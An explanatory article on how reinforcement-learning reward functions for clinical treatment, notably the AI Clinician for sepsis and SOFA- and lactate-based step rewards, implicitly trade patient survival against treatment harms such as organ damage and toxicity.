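# How clinical reinforcement learning weighs survival against treatment harm in its rewards

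## How a treatment decision becomes a reward to maximise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions that maximise the total of a numerical score, called the reward, over time. Researchers have applied it to medical decisions that doctors revise as a patient's condition changes, such as drug doses, fluids and ventilator settings. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys applications from intensive care to chronic disease. Few applications have reached patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a field with many treatment rules learned from old records but little evidence from actual use.

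The program needs a single number to maximise, but treatment has several outcomes. A dose that keeps more patients alive may also injure some of them. Somebody has to decide how much injury offsets a given gain in survival, and the reward reflects that decision even if nobody states it explicitly.

### Three treatments that can harm

In sepsis, an infection leads to organ failure, often with a steep fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. But excess fluid collects in the tissues and lungs, and vasopressors can deprive organs of blood. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on evidence it rates as low-certainty. After that, it accepts either liberal or restrictive use of fluids. *The Japanese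 Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled four randomised trials of early vasopressors and estimated that, per 1,000 patients, they led to 41 fewer deaths (interval from 80 fewer to 17 more), 23 fewer cases of fluid on the lungs and 4 more cases of organ damage from poor blood supply.

Chemotherapy damages healthy tissue as well as tumours. A meta-analysis cited in *De-Escalating Anticancer Treatment* linked shorter survival to receiving less than 80 to 85% of the planned dose intensity, and damage to the blood was one reason patients received less than planned. Yet among the 195 lung cancer patients in *Influence of chemotherapy intensity on opportunistic fungal infection risk*, fever with a low white-cell count occurred in 30.9% of those treated at high intensity and 13.2% of those treated at low intensity, with no significant difference in survival.

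Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and too much drives glucose dangerously low within hours. Intensive insulin treatment cut the development of eye disease by 76% in the DCCT, a diabetes trial, according to *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that intensive glucose lowering led to more episodes of severe low blood sugar and 20% higher mortality in ACCORD, a trial in long-standing type 2 diabetes, but it also cites later analyses that point to other predictors of death.

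### States, actions, rewards

In an invented example, a doctor gives a patient either a low or a high dose of a drug each day for three days. Each morning the doctor checks the patient's blood pressure and blood tests. These measurements are the state, and the dose is the action. The reward function assigns a number to each step of treatment: here, −10 on a day with serious toxicity, +100 on the third day if the patient goes home alive, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing the treatment in each state, such as "high dose while the blood pressure is low, low dose once it recovers".

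The return is the sum of rewards over the patient's course, with later rewards discounted. The discount factor, γ, is a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward once for each further step into the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a patient who suffers toxicity on the first day and goes home on the third has a return of −10 + 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 71. The value of a policy is the average return it would produce. Suppose that under the high-dose policy 80% of patients go home alive and 40% suffer toxicity on the first day, while under a policy that always gives low doses 75% go home alive and 10% suffer toxicity on the first day. The high-dose policy has a value of 0.81 × 80 − 0.40 × 10 = 60.8 and the low-dose policy has a value of 0.81 × 75 − 0.10 × 10 = 59.75, so a system that maximises this reward will recommend the high dose.

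A real system estimates a value for each action in each state rather than starting with those percentages. Many methods work backwards, setting the value of a dose today to today's reward plus γ times the value of the best choice available tomorrow. Linking each day's value to the next makes a death on the last day count against a dose given on the first. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives the full equations, known as the Bellman equations.

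The discount factor, γ, affects how much a shorter course of treatment counts relative to survival. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) divides sepsis treatment into four-hour steps, with a choice of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and assigns +100 for survival and −100 for death. With γ = 0.95, an average course of 13 steps and 21% mortality, the doctors' policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. Shortening the average course by one step in that formula raises the value by about 1.6 points, roughly as much as cutting mortality by 1.5 percentage points. Setting γ at 0.95 implies this trade-off between four hours in intensive care and patients' lives, though nobody argued for it.

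### Why the learning happens away from patients

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A program learning a video game occasionally makes a random move to see what happens, and it loses thousands of games before it plays well. Doctors cannot try random vasopressor doses on patients, and Gottesman and colleagues rule out experiments on patients without evidence that the new strategy may beat current practice. How much experimentation is acceptable depends on the risk. Zhao notes that researchers can rapidly randomise the messages in a health app, but that the same design would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

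Most clinical work is therefore offline reinforcement learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. The records show what happened under the behaviour policy, which is how the clinicians who produced them treated patients, and contain little or no evidence about treatments those clinicians avoided. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which was almost absent from the data, above aggressive treatment, which had poor recorded outcomes.

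Confounding is a further problem, because a hidden factor, such as how ill a patient looked, may have affected both the treatment and the outcome. Patients who accumulate more fluid die more often, but *Fluids in sepsis* cautions that observational data cannot show whether the fluid contributed to the deaths or was only a sign of more severe illness. Confounding also affects off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to judge a finished policy. One method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the new policy.

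The alternative is a simulator, a set of equations for how a tumour or a patient's glucose responds to a drug. The program can try any dose on as many simulated patients as it likes, but the policy it learns is only good for real patients who respond as the equations predict. Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, found that studies of chemotherapy dosing mostly used simulators. They doubted how far the results would carry over to real patients, since several of the simulations greatly simplified tumour behaviour.

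### The implied exchange rate

Return to the invented drug, leave discounting aside for a moment, and write the reward in general form:

reward = a × survival − b × toxicity

The weights affect which dose is best only through their ratio, b/a, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. This ratio is the reward function's implied exchange rate between the two outcomes. If a is 100 and b is 10, one case of serious toxicity counts as much as ten percentage points of a patient's chance of survival. Raising b to 20 doubles that to twenty points.

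The high dose raises survival from 75% to 80% and toxicity from 10% to 40%. If a patient's survival earns 100 points and toxicity subtracts b points, the average score is 80 − 0.40b for the high dose and 75 − 0.10b for the low dose.

| Weight on toxicity (b, with a = 100) | High dose | Low dose | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 74 | High |
| 15 | 74 | 73.5 | High |
| 20 | 72 | 73 | Low |

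The recommendation flips when b/a passes 5/30, or one sixth, even though the drug, the patients and the evidence are the same in every row. Restoring the discount factor of 0.9 also changes the recommendation at b = 15, from the high dose to the low dose, which now scores 59.25 against 58.8. This happens because survival comes on the third day and is discounted more than toxicity, which comes on the first. The weights alone can therefore give the wrong exchange rate between survival and toxicity.

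In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records of 47,144 stays to train two policies for treating pain. One was penalised only for average pain over the stay. The other was also penalised for death up to 30 days after discharge, with death given ten times the weight of an entire stay at maximum pain. Without discounting, that weighting would justify up to ten percentage points of added risk of death to relieve a whole stay of maximum pain. But the system discounts hourly at γ = 0.99, and the death penalty arrives only at the end. Over a stay of 100 hours, seen from admission, death therefore weighs about six times as much as maximum pain, and the acceptable added risk rises to about 17 points. Romero-Hernández and Camara report choosing their settings by how well the networks fitted held-out records, which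 does not measure how bad pain is compared with death.

The choice of weights substantially changed the recommended doses. For patients with more accompanying illnesses, the pain-only policy tended to recommend higher opioid doses, while the joint policy cut opioids and relied more on the sedative propofol. Patients whose actual treatment was closer to the pain-only policy died somewhat more often (a rank correlation of 0.119), and those whose treatment was closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.316). These associations come from old records and may be confounded, so they don't establish that either policy would cause or prevent deaths.

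A policy's score also means little outside the reward used to calculate it. In simulated early-stage cancer trials, *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) added a penalty for serious side effects to the reward. Compared with standard trial designs, the resulting policies gave fewer patients a dose above the highest tolerable one, but also gave fewer patients the highest tolerable dose, which such trials are meant to find. The policies earned the highest total reward, but the reward was designed to favour low toxicity, and the paper warns against treating the total as a universal measure of clinical performance.

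Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, an idea that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the reward hypothesis. On this view, outcomes do compete, but a weighted combination can represent them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that this holds in general, and points out that an agent trained on one combination cannot readily switch when priorities change. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues object on more practical grounds that designers usually guess at weights, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust until it seems acceptable, which leaves engineers making a decision that belongs to someone else. Guessing is also hard because outcomes need not change in proportion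 to the weights. In the invented example, raising b from 10 to 16 has no effect on the dose, but raising it to 17 reverses the choice of dose.

### Ways of handling competing outcomes

The simplest reward counts only survival. *medR* (2026) lists +100 for survival and −100 for death among the standard clinical rewards. This sets the toxicity weight b to zero, so any amount of toxicity is acceptable for even the smallest gain in survival. It also gives the program only one signal, at the end of a long course of treatment, from which to infer which of many doses helped. Partly for that reason, designers turn to weighted sums that also score changes in organ failure, tumour size or side effects at each step.

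Similarly, a risk curve turns each reading of a continuous measurement, such as glucose, into a penalty. The curve's steepness on either side of the healthy range determines how heavily the reward penalises low glucose relative to high glucose.

A constraint sets a limit on an outcome instead of weighing it against other outcomes. If no policy may cause toxicity in more than 20% of patients, the low dose is chosen in the example above, whatever the values of a and b. Zhao argues that absolute clinical prohibitions should be constraints, because a system can accept even a very large penalty if it gains more elsewhere. A limit on the average may still be too weak when a rare violation is severe, and Zhao suggests that blocking individual actions may then be necessary.

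Rankings ask for less. The designer states that one patient's outcome is better than another's without saying by how much.

A designer can also put off choosing weights and compute the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one outcome without worsening another. A doctor or patient can then choose from it at the time of treatment. Riachi and colleagues note that some policies on the frontier are not the best under any weighted sum. If the example also included a medium dose with 77% survival and 30% toxicity, neither of the other doses would beat it on both counts, but no choice of a and b would give it the highest score, so a designer who only adjusted weights would never see it recommended.

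## The AI Clinician for sepsis, rewarded for survival alone

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues at Imperial College London, MIT and the equipment maker Philips introduced the AI Clinician in October 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis, and was trained with a reward based only on survival. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, describes the AI Clinician as the most prominent system of its kind.

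### How the system learned its doses

The training data covered 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis, the number left after exclusions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. The team took up to 72 hours of each record around the onset of sepsis, cut it into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, which are the states. Fluid and vasopressors each have five levels, no dose and four bands of increasing dose, which gives 25 possible actions.

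Using 80% of the admissions, the team counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state. These counts formed a model of how patients respond, and policy iteration found the best policy within that model. It started with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated until no switch improved the policy. The only reward came at the end of a patient's record, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The team chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would matter nearly as much as early ones.

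The team built 500 such models from different groupings of the data. It kept the policy whose value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining 20% of admissions, then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in the eRI, a separate database run by Philips. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time, and on average it recommended less fluid than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give close to the recommended doses. Confounding could produce that pattern, since doctors may depart furthest from typical doses when a patient is unusually ill.

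### Converting the values into deaths

If p is the share of patients who survive, and discounting is left aside, the value of a policy is

value = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 100(2p − 1)

A value of 84.5 then corresponds to 92% survival, and 56.9 to 78%. But hospital mortality in the eRI was 16.4%, so the formula overstates deaths under the doctors by about five percentage points. Discounting explains most of the gap. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) put the average course at 14.42 steps. If courses in the eRI were about as long, a reward at the end is multiplied by 0.99^14.42, or 0.865, and a policy that saved every patient would score only 86.5.

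| Policy | Estimated value | Implied mortality, no discounting | Implied mortality, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 56.9 | 22% | 17% |
| AI Clinician | 84.5 | 8% | 1% |

The discounted figure for the doctors is close to the 16.4% of patients who died, which suggests that the second conversion is the better one. But that conversion also makes the result much harder to believe, because it implies that adjusting two treatments every intensive care unit already uses would prevent more than nine in ten deaths. Even the 8% in the cruder conversion would halve the observed mortality. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure without treating the underlying causes of sepsis. The 2018 paper itself notes that attempts over the previous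 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had all failed.

The spread of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. When the team resampled the eRI data, a quarter of its estimates for the AI Clinician were above 87.7, which is more than a policy would earn by saving every patient over a course of average length. Gottesman and colleagues had the same problem with their own sepsis model. Its policy was valued at about 70, when zero mortality at the usual length of stay would earn only about 50. Such values are more likely to come from a flaw in the estimate than from a policy that good. The AI Clinician's estimates came from weighted importance sampling, and Jeter and colleagues dispute whether that method gave a fair comparison.

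### Harms that earn no penalty

The AI Clinician receives +100 for every patient alive at 90 days, whether the patient went home well after a week or left after two months, on dialysis and missing several toes because vasopressors had cut off their blood supply. Disability, amputation and dialysis do not change the reward. Length of stay has little effect. Discounting slightly favours a shorter record, but the record covers at most 72 hours, so the weeks after that make no difference.

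The AI Clinician's reward therefore counts harm from the drugs only if it causes death. In the trials of early vasopressors pooled in the Japanese sepsis guidelines, there were an estimated 41 fewer deaths and 4 more cases of organ damage from poor blood supply per 1,000 treated patients. Each death avoided changes a patient's reward from −100 to +100, so without discounting, the average reward rises by 8.2 points. It would rise by the same amount if the drugs had damaged the organs of 400 survivors instead of 4.

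This matters because the policy would put patients on vasopressors for nearly twice as much of the time. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues say that most of the patients recommended a vasopressor would be on a low dose, and that they would be spared excess fluid, which has its own harms. That may well be true, but the reward doesn't favour a low dose over a high dose with the same survival. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out that each recommendation depends only on the patient's current state, so the system could call for sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. The reward doesn't penalise those changes either.

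A score based only on survival can miss other effects of treatment, as a randomised trial shows. *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (2014) assigned 776 patients to a mean arterial pressure target of 80 to 85 mmHg or 65 to 70 mmHg. At 90 days, 43.8% of the high-target group and 42.3% of the low-target group had died, a difference well within chance. The high-target group received more vasopressor for longer, and 6.7% of them developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 2.8% of the low-target group, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Among patients with chronic high blood pressure, however, the higher target reduced the need for dialysis. The Hospitalist reported rates of 31.7% with the higher target and 42.2% with the lower one.

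With +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, the low target averages 15.5 points per patient and the high target 12.4. The low target scores higher because of a difference in deaths that may be due to chance. The score omits the heart rhythm problems and the ten-percentage-point difference in dialysis, both of which a patient would want to know about.

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped develop the AI Clinician, also co-wrote a 2019 commentary with Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* mentions patients' quality of life after recovery and suggests that a reward could target the prevention of permanent organ damage.

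### Which deaths count

The eRI did not record survival at 90 days, so the team used hospital mortality for the test. In MIMIC-III, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so roughly two in five of the deaths that the original reward penalised happened after discharge. In the eRI test, a patient who died a week after discharge received a reward of +100. The team first checked that its method also performed well in MIMIC-III when trained on hospital mortality, but the headline values of 84.5 and 56.9 do not measure 90-day survival.

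Other researchers have deliberately chosen an earlier cut-off. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used hospital mortality because factors missing from the records could affect who dies over three months. *medR* stops even earlier, at discharge from intensive care, arguing that a system should be judged only on outcomes it can control. It warns that penalising a death 60 days after discharge could teach a system that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. An earlier cut-off ties the outcome more closely to the treatment, but it also excludes deaths that the treatment caused slowly, which are one of the few kinds of drug harm that the AI Clinician's 90-day reward could register.

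### The case for survival over blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues argued that the reward should also have included short-term goals, such as a normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients", and that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival. They cited trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation.

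The main blood pressure trial, the 776-patient one above, found that a higher target did not save lives, but it did not show that the higher target increased deaths. The oxygenation trial supports the argument much more strongly. In 2000 the ARDSNet group compared large and small ventilator breaths in 861 patients with severe lung injury. Doctors had used large breaths to bring blood gases closer to normal, and Ufberg, in *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, notes that patients given small breaths needed more oxygen and more airway pressure for the first several days. Yet mortality was 31.0% with small breaths and 39.8% with large ones, according to *Mechanical ventilation of acute respiratory distress syndrome*. A system rewarded for good blood gases in those first days could have learned to choose large breaths, despite their higher mortality.

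A closer parallel, which the reply does not cite, comes from a trial in septic shock. The trial, published in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2004, tested the drug 546C88 in 797 patients across 124 intensive care units. The drug blocks production of nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels, and *Vasopressor Therapy* confirms that it raised blood pressure as expected. But 59% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* attributes most of the extra deaths to cardiovascular failure, possibly because the drug narrowed the vessels too much. A reward for blood pressure would favour 546C88, whereas a reward of +100 for survival at 28 days and −100 for death would favour placebo, with an average score of +2 against −18 for the drug.

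The developers were right to distrust blood pressure as a substitute for survival, but their argument does not justify leaving everything except survival out of the reward. Blood pressure matters mainly because of what it may predict, whereas losing a foot or needing dialysis is bad for the patient whether or not it predicts death. The reply also departs from its own standard when it supports earlier use of vasopressors by citing a 2019 trial in which they improved control of shock, a short-term measure.

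### Learning from one outcome per patient

Survival may be the right goal but a poor signal to learn from. Jeter and colleagues say the AI Clinician could not learn how doses relate to blood pressure without short-term rewards. They rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and showed one patient whose pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. The example is weak evidence about the original system. Komorowski and colleagues replied that it came from a different model and a single hand-picked patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

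Learning from survival alone is still difficult. The training set contained 13,666 admissions, each with one outcome, but there were 18,750 possible pairs of state and treatment (750 × 25). Each outcome follows about 14 decisions, any of which might have helped or hurt. *medR* notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Riachi and colleagues consider a survival reward simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on organ-failure scores, but say that it requires more data and makes estimates of a policy's value less stable. Yu and colleagues also think a reward at the end of treatment makes more sense in medicine. They add that most healthcare studies of such sparse rewards involved only three or four decisions.

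The AI Clinician's model has the advantage of spreading the final reward back to earlier states. Suppose that patients in one state have a value of 20 and patients in another have a value of 60. The model credits a treatment that often moves patients from the first state to the second, regardless of what later happens to any one patient. The system can therefore learn something from each of the roughly 197,000 steps in its training data, provided that the 750 states separate patients whose prospects differ.

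The AI Clinician summarizes patient data in four-hour steps. Blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within a single step. Jeter and colleagues point out that the summary may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. A blood pressure reward would not fix this, because it would use the same summaries.

*medR* tested the objection more directly on 7,501 sepsis patients from a newer version of the Boston database. One policy was trained on a reward of +100 if the patient survived to discharge from intensive care and −100 if not, and another on changes in organ-failure scores at each step. Both policies and the doctors' decisions were then evaluated with a separate reward function written by a language model. The estimated values were −45.3 for the survival-trained policy, −13.1 for the organ-failure policy and −54.5 for the doctors. The survival-trained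 policy therefore scored worse than the other policy on a measure it had not been trained to improve. Among survivors, it matched the doctors' choices 25.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other policy, but this difference is small and matching doctors is not the same as treating patients well. The experiment gives some support to the objection but does not show that step-by-step rewards save more patients.

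*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, calls mortality a challenging objective because it comes after so many decisions. It instead rewards each step for lowering the predicted risk of death. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses rough short-term signals to rule out some treatments, then uses the sparse main reward to learn which of the remaining ones to choose. In simulated sepsis, this outperformed standard methods. The short-term signals can then narrow the options without replacing the main objective, although a misleading signal could still eliminate a good treatment.

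### Value judgements outside the reward

For safety, the AI Clinician's developers also restricted the system to actions that doctors took fairly often. They dropped any transition (a treatment in one state leading to a particular next state) that occurred fewer than five times in the data. Without such a rule, a treatment given to a few patients who happened to survive can look better than anything doctors normally do.

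The rule is fairly permissive, because the training data contain about 260 decisions per state on average, so five uses of a treatment amount to about 2%. Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the system recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen at most 5% of the time.

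Excluding rare treatments is a value judgement made outside the reward. The developers chose to forgo a possible gain rather than risk an untested treatment, so the system cannot recommend an unusual dose, however many lives the model predicts it would save. The exclusion may also account for some of the side effects that the reward ignores. If doctors rarely give very high doses of vasopressor because they fear damaging patients' limbs, the system will not recommend those doses either. The exclusion does not protect patients from harmful doses that doctors commonly give.

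The developers also excluded patients whose treatment doctors had apparently withdrawn. These were patients who received vasopressors, were taken off them by the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. The developers reasoned that decisions for these patients no longer aimed at survival and would have taught the system spurious lessons. Comfort may matter more to a dying patient than another day of life, but a reward of +100 or −100 based only on survival cannot account for it.

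## Sepsis rewards built from organ-failure scores and lactate

A reward that comes only at the end, like the AI Clinician's, is hard to learn from, and Riachi and colleagues add that it cannot account for secondary aims such as a shorter stay. Many researchers have therefore added smaller rewards at each step, based on measurements that tend to improve as patients recover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one widely copied version. It was published a year before the AI Clinician and shares two authors with it.

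They trained a neural network on 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, as in the AI Clinician. Their step rewards depend on the SOFA score and blood lactate. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score grades failure in six organ systems and totals 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. Lactate, reported in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.

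### The price of a rise in lactate

A patient who survives intensive care earns +15 at the end, and one who dies earns −15. At every earlier step, the reward is

reward = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function roughly equals its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so a single change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points. Raghu and colleagues wanted the step rewards to be too small to outweigh the final one. They tried several sets of weights before choosing these, but gave no clinical reason for the ratio between the SOFA and lactate weights.

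A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52, while a one-point rise in SOFA lowers it by 0.125. The lactate rise therefore counts as much as a SOFA rise of about 12 points, half of the 24-point scale. Even a lactate rise of 0.1 mmol/L lowers the reward more than a one-point rise in SOFA does.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) kept the general structure of the reward but changed the numbers. Survival earns +25 and death −25, the weight on a change in SOFA is 1, and the weight on lactate is still 2. (The printed formula subtracts a lactate reading from itself, presumably a misprint for the change between steps.) A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L now counts as much as a rise of about 1.5 SOFA points. The weight of lactate relative to SOFA differs by a factor of eight between the two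 papers, and neither offers clinical evidence for its choice.

Points in both rewards can also be converted into changes in the probability of survival. In the 2017 reward, survival and death are 30 points apart, so without discounting, each percentage point in the probability of survival is worth 0.3 points. In the 2022 reward, it is worth 0.5 points.

| Change in one step | Cost in 2017 | Equivalent loss of survival | Cost in 2022 | Equivalent loss of survival |
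|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA up 1 point | 0.125 | 0.4 percentage points | 1 | 2 percentage points |
| Lactate up 1 mmol/L | 1.52 | 5.1 percentage points | 1.52 | 3.0 percentage points |
| Lactate up 5 mmol/L | 2.00 | 6.7 percentage points | 2.00 | 4.0 percentage points |

The 2022 reward also subtracts a tenth of the SOFA score at every two-hour step. Twelve steps at a score of 10 subtract 12 points, the same as a 24-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Raghu and colleagues also say that a good reward should penalise high SOFA scores, but their formula doesn't do so directly. It subtracts 0.025 per step whether the score stays at 20 or at 1.

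### When step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Some step rewards speed up learning without changing the goal. To build one, assign each patient state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the healthier the patient looks. Whenever a patient moves from state s to state s′, add this to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function Φ is. The proof adds up the extra rewards over a patient's course. For a course of three steps, with the usual discounting, the sum is

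[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel because each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. This telescoping sum works for a course of any length. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. A policy cannot affect the state in which a patient arrives, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

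Setting the final potential to zero matters because hospital records often stop after a fixed time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that when a time limit cuts off an episode, the potential of the last state stays in the total reward. A policy could then earn more reward by making patients look healthy at the cutoff, such as hour 72.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program trained with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its estimates. A potential based on SOFA would therefore act as an informed first guess about which patients are doing well, and later evidence about survival could change it. The choice between 12 points of SOFA and 1.5 would affect how fast the program learned, but not which policy was best.

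Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about how states follow one another, any other kind of step reward may change the best policy.

### How the sepsis rewards can change it

Riachi and colleagues point out that Raghu's reward lacks the required potential-based form. The lactate term shows this most clearly, because tanh makes the total depend on how lactate got from one value to another. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.0 points and the four falls add 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the patient's total is 4.1 points higher, the same gain as raising the chance of survival by almost 14 percentage points. With potential-based shaping, the net change would be zero, apart from a small effect of discounting. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in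 shaped rewards to terms that are not potential-based.

For the same reason, the reward partly depends on how often doctors ordered lactate tests. If a dataset carries the last lactate result forward until the next test, a rise of 4 mmol/L found by one test lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while the same rise found in four equal steps lowers it by 6.1.

The SOFA terms come closer to the required form. Without discounting, the changes in SOFA add up to the last score minus the first, but the last score stays in the total. The reward for these changes is therefore 1 point lower for a patient who finishes at 8 than for one who starts at the same score and finishes at 0. Penalties for an unchanged score never cancel, so a patient whose SOFA score stays at 5 for two steps loses 0.05, while one whose score goes from 5 to 6 and back loses nothing.

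These departures can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy saves 80% of patients and keeps lactate steady, while another saves 82% but lets lactate rise by 0.5 mmol/L in a single step. Their final rewards average 9.0 and 9.6. The lactate rise subtracts 0.92 from the second policy's total, leaving 8.7, so the first policy is selected even though two more patients in every 100 die under it. Raghu and colleagues limited the possible damage by capping the network's target values at ±20, but none of the totals in this example comes near the cap.

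Whether a change in the best policy is a fault depends on why SOFA and lactate are in the reward. Raghu and colleagues say their objective is survival and the two measurements are indicators of health. Given that objective, a step reward that favours the 80% policy is a mistake. A designer could instead hold that organ failure is bad for patients even when they survive it, and would then want the best policy to change. But the weights would then determine how much organ failure is as bad as a death, and keeping them small enough not to outweigh the final reward doesn't justify any particular value. This argument is also stronger for SOFA than for lactate, which matters mainly as a warning sign but has by far the larger weight.

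*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids choosing separate weights by rewarding a fall in the predicted log-odds of death, the logarithm of the risk of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first prediction minus the last. Because they are the goal itself here, the log-odds scale determines how much each reduction in risk counts. Cutting a patient's risk from 30% to 20% earns 0.54, and cutting it from 3% to 2% earns 0.42. Preventing ten deaths among 100 very sick patients therefore counts only slightly more than preventing one among 100 healthier ones. Riachi and colleagues also point out that the predictor learned the risk of death under the doctors' treatment, which may differ from the risk under a new policy.

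### Vasopressors that count as organ failure

One of SOFA's six parts scores the heart and circulation, largely by the drugs a patient is receiving. In the original score, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg scores 1 point. Norepinephrine scores 3 points at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points above that.

Counting norepinephrine use as a sign of organ failure makes sense for describing how ill a patient is, since someone who needs the drug is usually sicker than someone who doesn't. It causes trouble in the reward for a system that decides whether to give the drug. When the system starts a low dose in a patient with low blood pressure, the cardiovascular part of the SOFA score rises from 1 to 3, even if the drug is working perfectly. Raghu's reward then subtracts 0.25, equivalent to 0.8 percentage points of survival. The 2022 reward subtracts 2 points, equivalent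 to 4 percentage points, and another 0.2 for every two hours that the higher score lasts. Stopping the drug before the record ends cancels the initial penalty.

Fluids have no such penalty, because SOFA has no item for them. If fluid and norepinephrine would restore a patient's blood pressure equally well, the reward is higher for fluid, even though excess fluid also causes harm.

This penalty might be a useful rough way to account for the damage vasopressors can do, but its size comes from a scale designed to describe illness and is unrelated to how often the drugs injure limbs or disturb heart rhythm.

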